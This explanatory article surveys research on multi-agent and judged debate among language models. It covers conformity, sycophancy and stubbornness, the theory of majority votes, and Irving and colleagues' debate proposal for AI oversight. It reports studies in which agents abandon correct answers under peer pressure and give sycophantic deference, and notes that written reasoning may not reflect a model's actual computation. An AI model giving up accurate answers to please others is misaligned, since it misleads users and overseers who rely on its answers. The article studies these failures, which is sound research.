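# Conformity and stubbornness among language models in multi-agent debate

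## What multi-agent debate is and how a change of answer is scored

Multi-agent debate is a way to get one answer from several large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the group's answer. Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different procedure, judged debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a separate judge, human or model, picks the winner. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, distinguish the two and mention that some researchers call the multi-agent form "deliberation".

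Both procedures depend on how a model responds to disagreement. It may give up a correct answer or keep a wrong one despite good reasons to change it, and neither failure is easy for an observer to recognise.

### Answering, reading, answering again

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024, first posted in 2023) describes the version of multi-agent debate that later experiments adapt.

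1. In the blind round, also called round 0, each agent (one running copy of a model, with its own conversation) answers the question and gives reasons without seeing any other agent's work.
2. The software running the debate pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's next prompt.
3. Each agent writes a new response, with the question, its own previous response and the others' responses in view.
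4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Agent i gives response g(i, t) in round t. In the blind round, g(i, 0) depends only on the question. From round 1 on, g(i, t) depends on the question, the agent's own previous response g(i, t−1), and the previous response g(j, t−1) of every other agent j. Each response is a random draw from the model's distribution over possible texts, so an agent can answer the same prompt differently on a second run.

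Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds. Their prompts end by asking for "an updated response", which already encourages a change of answer. They found that changing the wording, for instance by presenting the other agents' opinions as "additional advice", could make debates longer or shorter. They described this as adjusting how much a model trusts its own output over that of others. They also called the agents "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so.

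Debate was meant to reduce two common faults of language models, confident false statements and faulty jumps in reasoning. Asking a single model to check itself takes less computation, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a weakness called "degeneration of thought", in which further reflection can entrench a solution the model is already confident in, whether it is right or wrong. Other agents might raise objections that the model does not raise against itself. Du and colleagues hoped debate would do more than spread a correct answer that one agent already had. On their account, agents could reach the right answer by criticizing one another even if all of them had started out wrong.

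Researchers came to treat agreement as a sign of correctness by analogy with checking one's own work. Du and colleagues describe a student finding the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. She can notice the right angle and halve 3 × 4, or use the law of cosines to find an angle and calculate the area from that. If both methods give 6, she has good reason to be more confident, because mistakes in the two methods would rarely produce the same wrong number. A biographer who finds the same date in several sources reasons in the same way.

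The analogy holds only as long as the routes are separate. Copies of one model share training and therefore tend to share mistakes, even in the blind round. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, specify that their agents answer "independently" only in the sense of not communicating. This is weaker than statistical independence, which affects how much a vote gains from extra voters. After the blind round the agents do communicate, so their answers are no longer independent even in the weaker sense. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, point out that three agreeing agents may then amount to three pieces of evidence, or to a single decision that two of them copied.

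### Arguing before a judge

Judged debate began with a problem in AI safety. People can train a model by rating its behaviour only when they can tell good behaviour from bad. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed a zero-sum game for questions that people cannot judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

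In their everyday example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first agent says the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about passports at the start, because each agent had a reason to bring up any weakness in the other's case. The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

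Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose one agent states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can test whether a single number is prime. The agent must also split that total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. The agent then divides that half, and they repeat the process until the dispute is about a single number that the judge can check. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the problem's size) can settle problems in the class NP by checking one proposed solution. By watching two perfect debaters, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy,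 since no trained model plays perfectly. The honest debater may also need an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original framework lets the honest debater simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps, and presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

In the 2018 game of judged debate, both agents choose what to defend, they may choose the same answer, and neither has to lie. People often describe judged debate as a contest between assigned sides, but Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie only in their experiments. They reasoned that if honesty beats every liar, an agent trained to play well would become honest. Later experiments with assigned sides use the same shortcut, so one debater has to defend something false.

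The prompt in multi-agent debate asks for a change of mind, whereas in judged debate an agent that switches its line concedes and loses. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion where both sides learn. An agent that keeps arguing its side in judged debate is therefore only doing what the game requires. Stubbornness as a fault means keeping a position, or one's confidence in it, when the opposing case should have lowered that confidence. To detect it in a debater, an experimenter has to get the debater's estimate of its chance of winning separately from its arguments.

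### Five agents and one question

An invented example shows how researchers score changes of answer in multi-agent debate. Five agents answer a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. In the blind round, before they see one another's answers, agents 1 and 2 choose B and agents 3, 4 and 5 choose C, so the majority vote is C. The agents then read one another's answers, and agent 2 switches to C.

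A flip is a change of answer between rounds. Agent 2 flipped from right to wrong, and because it gave up a correct answer under disagreement, it also caved. A flip can also go from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. The table shows how agent 2's flip affects the scores, alongside some other possible outcomes.

| What happens after the blind round | Answers of agents 1 to 5 | Agents right | Group's answer |
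|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | B B C C C | 2 | C, wrong |
| Agent 2 switches to C | B C C C C | 1 | C, wrong |
| Agents 1 and 2 both switch to C | C C C C C | 0 | C, wrong and unanimous |
| Agent 2 switches to C, agent 3 to B | B C B C C | 2 | C, wrong |
| Agent 3 switches to B | B B B C C | 3 | B, right |
| Agent 5 switches to D | B B C C D | 2 | Tie between B and C |

Agent 2's flip does not lower the group's score, because the group was already wrong. If agent 1 follows, the score is still the same, but a reader of the result now sees all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Group accuracy does not capture this unanimity. When agents 2 and 3 swap answers, the group's answer and the number of right agents stay the same, although two of the five agents have changed their minds in opposite directions. Agent 5's move from C to D makes no agent more correct, but it breaks the majority,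 so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

Flips can also cancel out across questions. Suppose that on this question agent 3 switches to B and the group becomes right, while on another question three agents start right, two start wrong, and one of the three switches to the wrong answer, making the group wrong. The group had one of the two questions right before the exchange and has one right after it. Hao and colleagues track the direction of each flip as well as the majority answer because an unchanged score can result from a debate that changed nothing or from one that did as much harm as good.

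Rates need the same care as totals because their denominators can differ. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) defines the harmful revision rate as the share of initially right answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial revision rate as the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. If one of agents 2 and 3 changes from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right, the harmful rate is one in two and the beneficial rate is one in three. Comparing the rates can mislead badly when most answers start right. If 80 of 100 answers are right in the blind round, a harmful rate of 10% means eight new errors, while a beneficial rate of 30% means only six corrections.

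A wrong agent can copy a right answer only if some peer holds it, so Hao and colleagues separate cases with a correct peer from cases without one. Some questions have no right answer. Of the 2,400 questions that Batra and colleagues assembled, 700 have no reference answer, and on those a change of answer shows that an agent was influenced, but not whether the influence was good.

### What can lie behind a flip

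The direction of agent 2's flip is a matter of record. The cause is harder, and there are several candidates.

Agent 2 may be unstable on this question, meaning that it would have changed its answer if asked again. Hao and colleagues call this reconsideration instability. A model that was almost as likely to give a different answer at first needs little pressure to switch, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats switching under pressure as a function of how uncertain the model was beforehand.

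Agent 2 may instead have switched to C because three others said C. This is conformity, which means adopting the peers' answer because they hold it, whether or not it is right. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955. Under informational influence, a person treats others' judgments as evidence about the truth. Under normative influence, a person goes along to avoid conflict or to be accepted. Both produce the same outward behaviour, so Bito and colleagues use a vote with no correct answer, on whether to display an apple or a banana, and vary whether the ballot is named or anonymous. If the peers' choice gets more votes when the ballot is named, the extra votes can't be a response to evidence, because naming the ballot adds no information about the fruit.

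Informational conformity can be reasonable. If three colleagues disagree with you, you have reason to doubt yourself, and the more reliable and independent they are, the stronger that reason is. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) is organised around the question of whether following peers improves the answer.

An agent may also change its answer because a peer made a good argument, for instance by pointing out a condition that the agent had overlooked. In that case, the agent would have changed its answer even if only one peer had made the point. Agent 3's switch to B could be a justified correction of this kind. Agent 2's switch cannot be a justified correction because C is wrong, but it may still have been a sensible response to a plausible argument with a hidden flaw.

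Finally, sycophancy is agreeing with a user or another speaker at the expense of accuracy. Hu and Qu use the word only for deference to a user's preference, while Wynn and colleagues extend it to other agents because a habit learned from pleasing human raters may carry over. *Pander Score* (2026) measures sycophancy as the slope of a model's expressed confidence in a claim against the user's apparent confidence, with the claim held fixed. A slope near zero means no deference. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as ordinary updating on new information that gives a person's assertion too much weight, rather than as a bid for approval, which is the usual view. If that is right, there is no clear line between sycophancy and conformity, and training a model to resist wrong users may also make it resist correct ones.

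The transcript shows none of this. Agent 2 will probably write that it has reviewed the other solutions and now finds C convincing, and it could write this in any of the cases above. Batra and colleagues add, citing earlier work on single models, that a model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. More fundamentally, a claim about what caused agent 2's answer depends on what it would have answered if the messages had been different, and a transcript records only what happened. *BASIL* (2025) identifies the corresponding problem for sycophancy, which is distinguishing deference from a rational response to new evidence.

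So the experimenter also has to test what the agent does under other conditions. The basic test is a no-peer control, in which the agent reconsiders its answer without seeing any other agent's. Batra and colleagues send the same message for the same number of rounds but remove the peers' responses, so that extra computing time can't explain a difference. Hao and colleagues start from the same blind answer and run three versions in parallel: no peers, the peers' answers alone, and the peers' answers with reasons. If agent 2 changes its answer without peers, they count the change as instability. If it keeps its answer without peers but adopts C when it sees the peers' answers alone, they call it strict conformity. If it keeps its answer in both of those versions and adopts C only when it sees the reasons, they call it reasoning-only peer adoption.

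Hao and colleagues say that even these labels only describe patterns of response. The last label is also weaker than it sounds, because a version with reasons is longer and may repeat the answer more often, so a change there doesn't prove that the agent followed the argument. Responses also vary from run to run, so keeping its answer once in the control doesn't prove that an agent is stable. The comparison is therefore better for estimating rates over many questions than for explaining a single change of answer. Hu and Qu add a condition in which agent 2 sees the statement "The answer is C" without being told who said it. If this changes agent 2's answer as much as three peers do, the fact that the peers hold that answer is a poor explanation for the change.

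### Models as judges and critics

Language models also evaluate one another outside debates. A model judge scores answers or picks between them, and a judge panel combines the verdicts of several judges. A model critic looks for errors in another model's answer. Irving and colleagues imagined a system that would both answer questions and point out flaws in answers, but those criticisms might themselves be flawed, and this problem led them to propose debate.

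When a benchmark has no answer key, a judge's verdicts can serve as scores. Du and colleagues asked models for short biographies of 524 computer scientists and had a prompted model check the results against reference facts. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a study of committees debating opinion-survey questions, a model judge decides whether a member's written position has changed, so the count of changes depends partly on the judge. The evaluation system ChatEval has a team of models in different roles debate the quality of a text. Verdicts also serve as reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts a model to make highly scored outputs more likely. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human judge's decisions and letting it judge most debates. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters,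 provided that judging is easier than debating. Wynn and colleagues cite work that trains answering models and critics together. A mistaken verdict makes a benchmark score inaccurate, and in training it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever persuaded the judge, including a confident argument for a wrong answer.

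## What theory says debate can add to a vote

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of its voters, even before any discussion. Suppose three agents answer a two-option question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five such agents raise this to 83.7%. According to Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

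A debate therefore has to be more accurate than a majority vote on the answers its agents give before seeing each other's. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, that vote is right about 78% of the time. A debate that also reaches 78% has used much more computation for the same accuracy.

With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a lower bound on how often the vote succeeds in this case, but it is of little use for small groups. If there are four options and agents pick the right one 40% of the time and the runner-up 30% of the time, the bound applies only to groups of more than 400. A second bound covers small groups whose members are right more than half the time. For three voters who are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees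 a success rate of only 21%, while the actual rate is 78.4%.

### How many independent voters a group is worth

He, Qiao and colleagues point out in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) that shared training makes language models unlikely to meet the independence condition. A short derivation gives the size of the loss.

Score each of n voters 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and let each score have variance σ². If the voters are independent, the average score has variance σ²/n. Now let every pair of scores have correlation r. The variance of the sum then contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

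variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

A group of m independent voters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective independent voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three voters with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and three with r = 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.03. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand voters are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

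The formula matches the spread of the average score, but it does not give the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how the errors overlap. A low m also doesn't prove that the answers are bad. Suppose three agents end a debate all correct on the same 90% of questions and all wrong on the rest. Their correlation is 1 and they are worth one voter, yet they beat the blind vote's 78.4%. However, their agreement no longer adds evidence that an answer is correct. Agents that copy one another raise r during a debate, and panels of model judges with similar training may have a high r from the start.

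He et al. had three agents from different vendors debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Overruling the majority in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. Independent voters would also lose correct answers this way, though He et al. blame correlated errors. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, the lone dissenter is right in 30% of the splits. The low rate of splits is better evidence of correlation, since the agents split on only 39% of questions and those independent voters would split on 63%. Some of the agents' agreement may come from the debate, and some from easy questions that every agent gets right.

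### When an agent should switch

Suppose an agent has chosen option A on a two-option question and then learns that two peers chose B. All three are right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing else favours either option. If A is correct, the agent was right and both peers were wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. If B is correct, the agent was wrong and both peers were right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The chance that B is correct is 0.147 / (0.063 + 0.147), or 70%, the same as if the agent had seen only one peer's answer and had none of its own, because its answer and the other peer's cancel out. The agent should therefore switch to B.

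The same calculation gives different advice when the peers are weaker or have copied.

| The agent's accuracy | Peers who disagree | Chance that the agent's first answer is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Two independent peers, each 70% accurate | 30% | Switch |
| 70% | Two copies of one 70% accurate peer | 50% | Either |
| 80% | Two independent peers, each 55% accurate | 73% | Stay |
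| 80% | Seven independent peers, each 55% accurate | 49.5% | Switch, barely |

Any number of copies counts only once. Having more answer options can make a majority more persuasive, because independent errors would usually fall on different wrong answers. With four options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, two independent dissenters who agree with each other are right about 84% of the time in the 70% case. This advantage disappears if most errors fall on the same wrong answer.

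Switching to the majority's answer is therefore not an error in itself, even when the majority turns out to be wrong. But a real agent has to guess how accurate its peers are on the particular question and, from the second round on, how independent they still are.

The calculation also shows a limit to what agents can gain by exchanging only their answers. If equally accurate, independent agents all follow this rule on two-option questions, each adopts the majority answer. Every agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%, but the group's answer is the same as in the blind vote. To do better than the vote, the agents need information that a count of answers leaves out, such as a sign of who is more reliable on this question or a reason that a peer can check.

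### Beliefs that drift nowhere on average

Choi and colleagues model a debate in which agents only count answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with those weights, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Over many draws, it gives each answer in proportion to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent it observed giving that answer, including itself.

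In an example with three identical agents, each starts with a weight of 2.1 on the right answer and 0.9 on the wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. Together, an agent's two weights count for as much as the three answers it is about to read.

| Right answers in the blind round | Probability | Each agent's chance of being right next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 68.3% |
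| 1 | 18.9% | 51.7% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 35.0% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is again 70%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Those agents' answers are then right, on average, as often as the agent's own belief predicts, so adding them to its weights doesn't change its belief on average.

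The theorem is about the average agent, so the group's vote can still get worse. In this example, a second vote is right 76.5% of the time, down from 78.4%, because all three agents now share a belief that chance has pushed up or down. Each agent would be right more often if it simply adopted the majority answer, but the agents miss this gain because they respond in proportion to their weights.

To test the idea, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models, on seven benchmarks. With Qwen, the blind vote averaged 76.9% and the best debate format 73.8%. With Llama, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate beat the vote on some benchmarks. On commonsense questions, for example, Qwen scored 85.7% with debate and 83.0% with the blind vote. When three GPT-4 agents debated on four benchmarks, they scored within about 1.5 points of their blind vote.

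The evidence for the martingale is more mixed. Choi and colleagues repeated individual rounds five times on a formal logic benchmark, and average accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the round before. They also describe accuracy across rounds as essentially flat, but Qwen's agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds, and Llama's rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic between the first two. In the first of these round-by-round results, Qwen's agents average 54% on arithmetic, while single Qwen agents scored 81%. This gap suggests that the series begins after the first exchange. If so, its flat stretch follows a large fall that the theorem does not predict.

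The theorem's condition holds when identical agents all read one another, when agents read only themselves, and when identical agents are split into separate, fully connected groups. It can fail when three agents are connected in a line and each reads only its neighbours. In groups of different models, individual beliefs can drift even though the average need not. For example, if two agents have equal total weights of 2 and beliefs of 80% and 50%, their expected beliefs after reading each other are 72.5% and 57.5%, and the average stays at 65%. Choi and colleagues also leave out debates in which agents speak in turn and later speakers answer with newer information.

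Real debates most clearly violate the assumption that a peer's message counts as one vote whatever it contains. The reasons in a message can be better or worse than the answer's popularity would suggest, and several later papers add this to the model. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights answers by the agents' confidence and proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence tracks correctness. A more diverse set of first answers only improves the starting point. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent adds its own critique of what it has read, and belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions.

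*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when debate raises belief in the right answer. If counting answers alone would put 40% of the weight on the right answer, then checking the reasons raises belief in it when more than 40% of the weight they add goes to that answer, and lowers belief when less does. Persuasive bad arguments can therefore make debate worse than counting answers alone. For a correct minority to win, its advantage from the reasons must also be larger than the majority's lead in votes and prior belief.

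These proofs give sufficient conditions for debate to help, but each assumes that confidence, critique or checking favours the truth, and only an experiment can establish whether it does. Zhao and colleagues report that debates among copies of Qwen2.5-3B behaved like the martingale, while debates with the newer Qwen3-4B kept a gain over the vote. With Qwen3-4B, a vote over 20 separate answers averaged 71.6% on eight test sets, and ordinary debate with the same computing budget averaged 74.8%. Most of that gap comes from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the vote averaged 77.5% and debate averaged 78.3%, so the general advantage looks small.

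### How repeated answers entrench themselves

A rational agent counts copied answers once. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyse an agent that counts every repetition in full. It infers a hidden "concept" behind the question and the responses it has read, and then writes its next response from that concept. For a multiplication question, the concept might be the correct procedure or a mistaken one. The probability of a new response z is proportional to a sum over all concepts θ:

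Σ P(z | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × [P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)].

The factors before the bracket describe how the agent would respond alone. The bracketed product contains the n responses from the previous round, and Estornell and Liu call it the "skew" caused by other agents.

The skew is a product, so each repeated response multiplies it. Suppose that, given the question alone, the correct concept is four times as likely as a misconception, and that a certain wrong response is twice as likely to come from the misconception as from the correct concept. One such response cuts the odds in favour of the correct concept to two to one, and a second makes them even. After three, the odds favour the misconception by two to one, and after ten, by 256 to one. The result is the same even if nine of the ten responses are copies of the first.

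Estornell and Liu derive three results from this. First, as the number of identical agents grows without limit, the probability that the leading concept changes from one round to the next approaches zero. Second, as similar responses multiply, their shared concept comes to determine the next response, outweighing other responses and the question itself. Third, the expected accuracy of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. A misconception here is a wrong concept that, in the agent's estimation, explains most questions of a certain kind better than the right one. Adding more models with similar training is therefore unlikely to help.

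To test whether real models conform to their peers, Estornell and Liu showed them 11 responses and varied how many gave a randomly chosen target answer. GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B became more likely to give that answer as its share rose. This agrees with the theory, but a rational agent with independent peers would do the same, so the test cannot show that the models gave the repeated answer too much weight.

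Estornell and Liu also tried to reduce the repetition. They kept the most varied responses and those closest in meaning to the question, and had a model find and correct misconceptions in them. On school-level multiple-choice questions, a single GPT-3.5 agent was 73% accurate, while six copies reached 74% after ordinary debate and 79% with all three changes. The comparison leaves out a blind majority vote, so it doesn't show whether even the improved debate was more accurate than voting alone.

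Real debates differ from the theory in two ways. The first two results are limits for very large numbers of agents or responses, while most debates have between three and ten agents. The theory also assumes that the question and transcript affect an agent's next response only through the concept the agent infers from them. A real language model can recheck a particular line of a peer's arithmetic, or copy the final answer without adopting any idea behind it. Rechecking could help a group overturn a wrong majority that would be nearly fixed under the theory, while blind copying could entrench one even faster.

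### A threshold for runaway agreement

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asks how much randomness it takes to stop a small lean from becoming a consensus. The model comes from the physics of magnets, where many small parts influence their neighbours until they point the same way. Code two possible answers as +1 and −1, and let m(t) be the group's average answer in round t. A value of 0 is an even split, and +1 or −1 is unanimity. For identical agents,

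m(t + 1) = tanh[(λ × z × m(t) + h + b) / T] + noise.

Here λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of peers each agent reads, h is the pull of the correct answer, and b is a bias toward one option. T is the sampling temperature, and higher values make a model's choice of words more random. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Without h, b and noise, a small lean grows if λz/T is above 1 and shrinks otherwise. If λz/T is 2, a lean of 0.1 (a 55–45 split) grows over four rounds to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and then 0.85 (roughly 93–7). If it is 0.5, the lean roughly halves each round. Physicists call this switch a phase transition. Most debates have so few participants that chance makes the change gradual rather than sharp. The mechanism can amplify a correct lean as readily as a biased one.

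Okawa first tested the model on choices with no right answer: picking one of two letters, or assigning a task to Jane or John. Across several model families, low temperatures turned weak biases into near-unanimity. This could happen without conformity, because less random agents pick their favourite option more consistently. Even if λ is zero, a bias of 0.1 gives an average of 0.10 at T = 1 but 0.76 at T = 0.1. Consensus also weakened when each agent saw fewer peers, which is better evidence for peer influence. However, Okawa's estimates of λ were negative for the GPT-4.1 models, which would mean that they moved away from their peers. DeepSeek V3 had the strongest positive value.

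In the investment test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own over seven rounds. Okawa repeated this 50 times at each temperature. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the groups settled on portfolios dominated by US stocks within one or two exchanges, and their returns were lower. Conformity is a less certain explanation for this convergence because λ is negative for this model family. There is also no correct share of US stocks, and Okawa measured returns over only about five weeks, which she acknowledges is short.

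The judging test has a clearer standard because Okawa checked the agents' choices against human preferences. Groups of six agents, either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4, compared answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to 148 prompts. At low temperatures, each group converged on its own model's answers, and agreement with the human preferences fell.

The judges exchanged only their choices, and the investment agents added a sentence or two of explanation. The equation leaves out reasons and any memory of earlier rounds, so it fits these exchanges better than a debate in which agents examine one another's reasoning. It also assumes identical agents, although Okawa extends it to mixed groups and predicts weaker agreement among them. As predicted, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 together reached a weaker consensus than three copies of one model on a task without a right answer. In the judging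 test, mixing agents with temperatures from 1.3 to 1.7 reduced their preference for their own model's answers and raised their agreement with the human labels.

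## Accuracy before and after open debates among models

Wynn and colleagues tested directly whether debate improves on a blind vote by letting models debate freely and scoring the group's majority answer before and after. They used three models of unequal strength, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and formed every possible group of three, from three copies of one model to one copy of each. Each group answered blind, then debated for two rounds.

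Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. CommonSenseQA contains everyday multiple-choice questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and GSM8K contains school word problems with numerical answers. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of the MMLU questions correctly, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote, in percent, before and after debate for seven of the ten groups.

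| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPTs | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPTs, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPTs, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llamas | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llamas | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
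| Two Llamas, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Across all ten groups, accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons and rose in nine. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, was in the group of one Llama and two Mistrals.

After debate, all ten groups lost accuracy on CommonSenseQA, while six gained accuracy on the math word problems in GSM8K. Part of the reason may be that models can check a peer's answer to a word problem by redoing the arithmetic, but have little to check in a commonsense question. For example, one CommonSenseQA question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing. A model can make a reasonable case for several of the options, which include "disintegrating", "wearing out" and "falling apart".

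### Whether the stronger models gave way

Wynn and colleagues emphasise that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Their results for two GPTs and one weaker model only weakly support this. Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, but by at most 2.2 points, and every change is smaller than the larger of the two standard errors reported with it. Those errors may overstate the uncertainty in the changes, because a hard sample of questions would lower scores both before and after debate. Even so, these six comparisons are not enough to conclude that one weak model lowers the accuracy of a group with two strong ones.

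Among groups with a majority of stronger models, accuracy fell clearly only for two Llamas and one weaker Mistral, which lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every test. Three Llamas also lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points, so roughly half of the loss occurs without Mistral.

A group of one GPT model and two Llama models scored 65.0% on MMLU when the agents voted before reading each other's answers, and 68.0% after debate. GPT alone scored 82.6%, so the first vote lost most of GPT's advantage over the Llama models, and debate recovered a little of it.

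The starting scores of mixed groups also depend on how the experimenters settle ties. A group of one GPT and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on GSM8K before debate and 87.8% after it. A majority of the three can be right only if at least one Mistral is right. Each Mistral is right about 34% of the time, so this can happen on at most about 68% of questions. On many of the other questions, the three agents must have given three different answers, and the tie-breaking rule must have picked GPT's. With a different rule, the score before debate would have been lower, and the same debates might have counted as a gain.

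A drop in the accuracy of the group's vote doesn't show which model changed its answer. If both Llamas start right and Mistral starts wrong, the vote goes wrong only if a Llama changes its answer. If one Llama and Mistral start right, a change by either is enough to make the vote wrong. Testing the claim that stronger models give way to weaker ones therefore requires counting how often each model changes its answer.

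Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. On GSM8K, Llama, the middle model in strength, gave up right answers far more often than GPT, the strongest, or Mistral, the weakest. This looks more like a weakness of Llama than an effect of model strength. It would also explain why debate on GSM8K raised accuracy in some groups with Llama and lowered it in others, because an agent that switches readily gains from a partner that is usually right and loses when its partners are often wrong.

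Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, but a rational agent would also give way more often to two dissenters than to one, and an agent that is alone with the right answer was probably unsure about the question. The experiment had no control without peers. Wynn and colleagues also found that agents that had kept right answers in the first exchange were more likely to give them up in the second. They cite a study of sycophancy in debate by Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that disagreement among agents declined as a debate went on, and that this decline was associated with lower accuracy.

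Wynn and colleagues then tried to keep agents from abandoning right answers by promising them a reward. Political scientists had found that people answer factual questions with less partisan bias when they earn money for accuracy. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise its total payoff. Agents did not switch from right to wrong answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

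This failure is weak evidence about why the agents switch. The payoff was only a sentence in the prompt, which still asked for "an updated answer" after presenting the other agents' solutions. An agent that treats its peers' answers as evidence also has no reason to stop following them when its goal is a correct answer.

### Ten copies with and without peers

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with two controls to separate the effect of peers from the effect of a second attempt. In each condition, ten copies of one small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In debate, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the first control, which the researchers call self-correction, the copies received the same request to revise but saw no peer answers. In the second, they read reasoning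 about unrelated questions, which made the prompt longer without adding relevant information.

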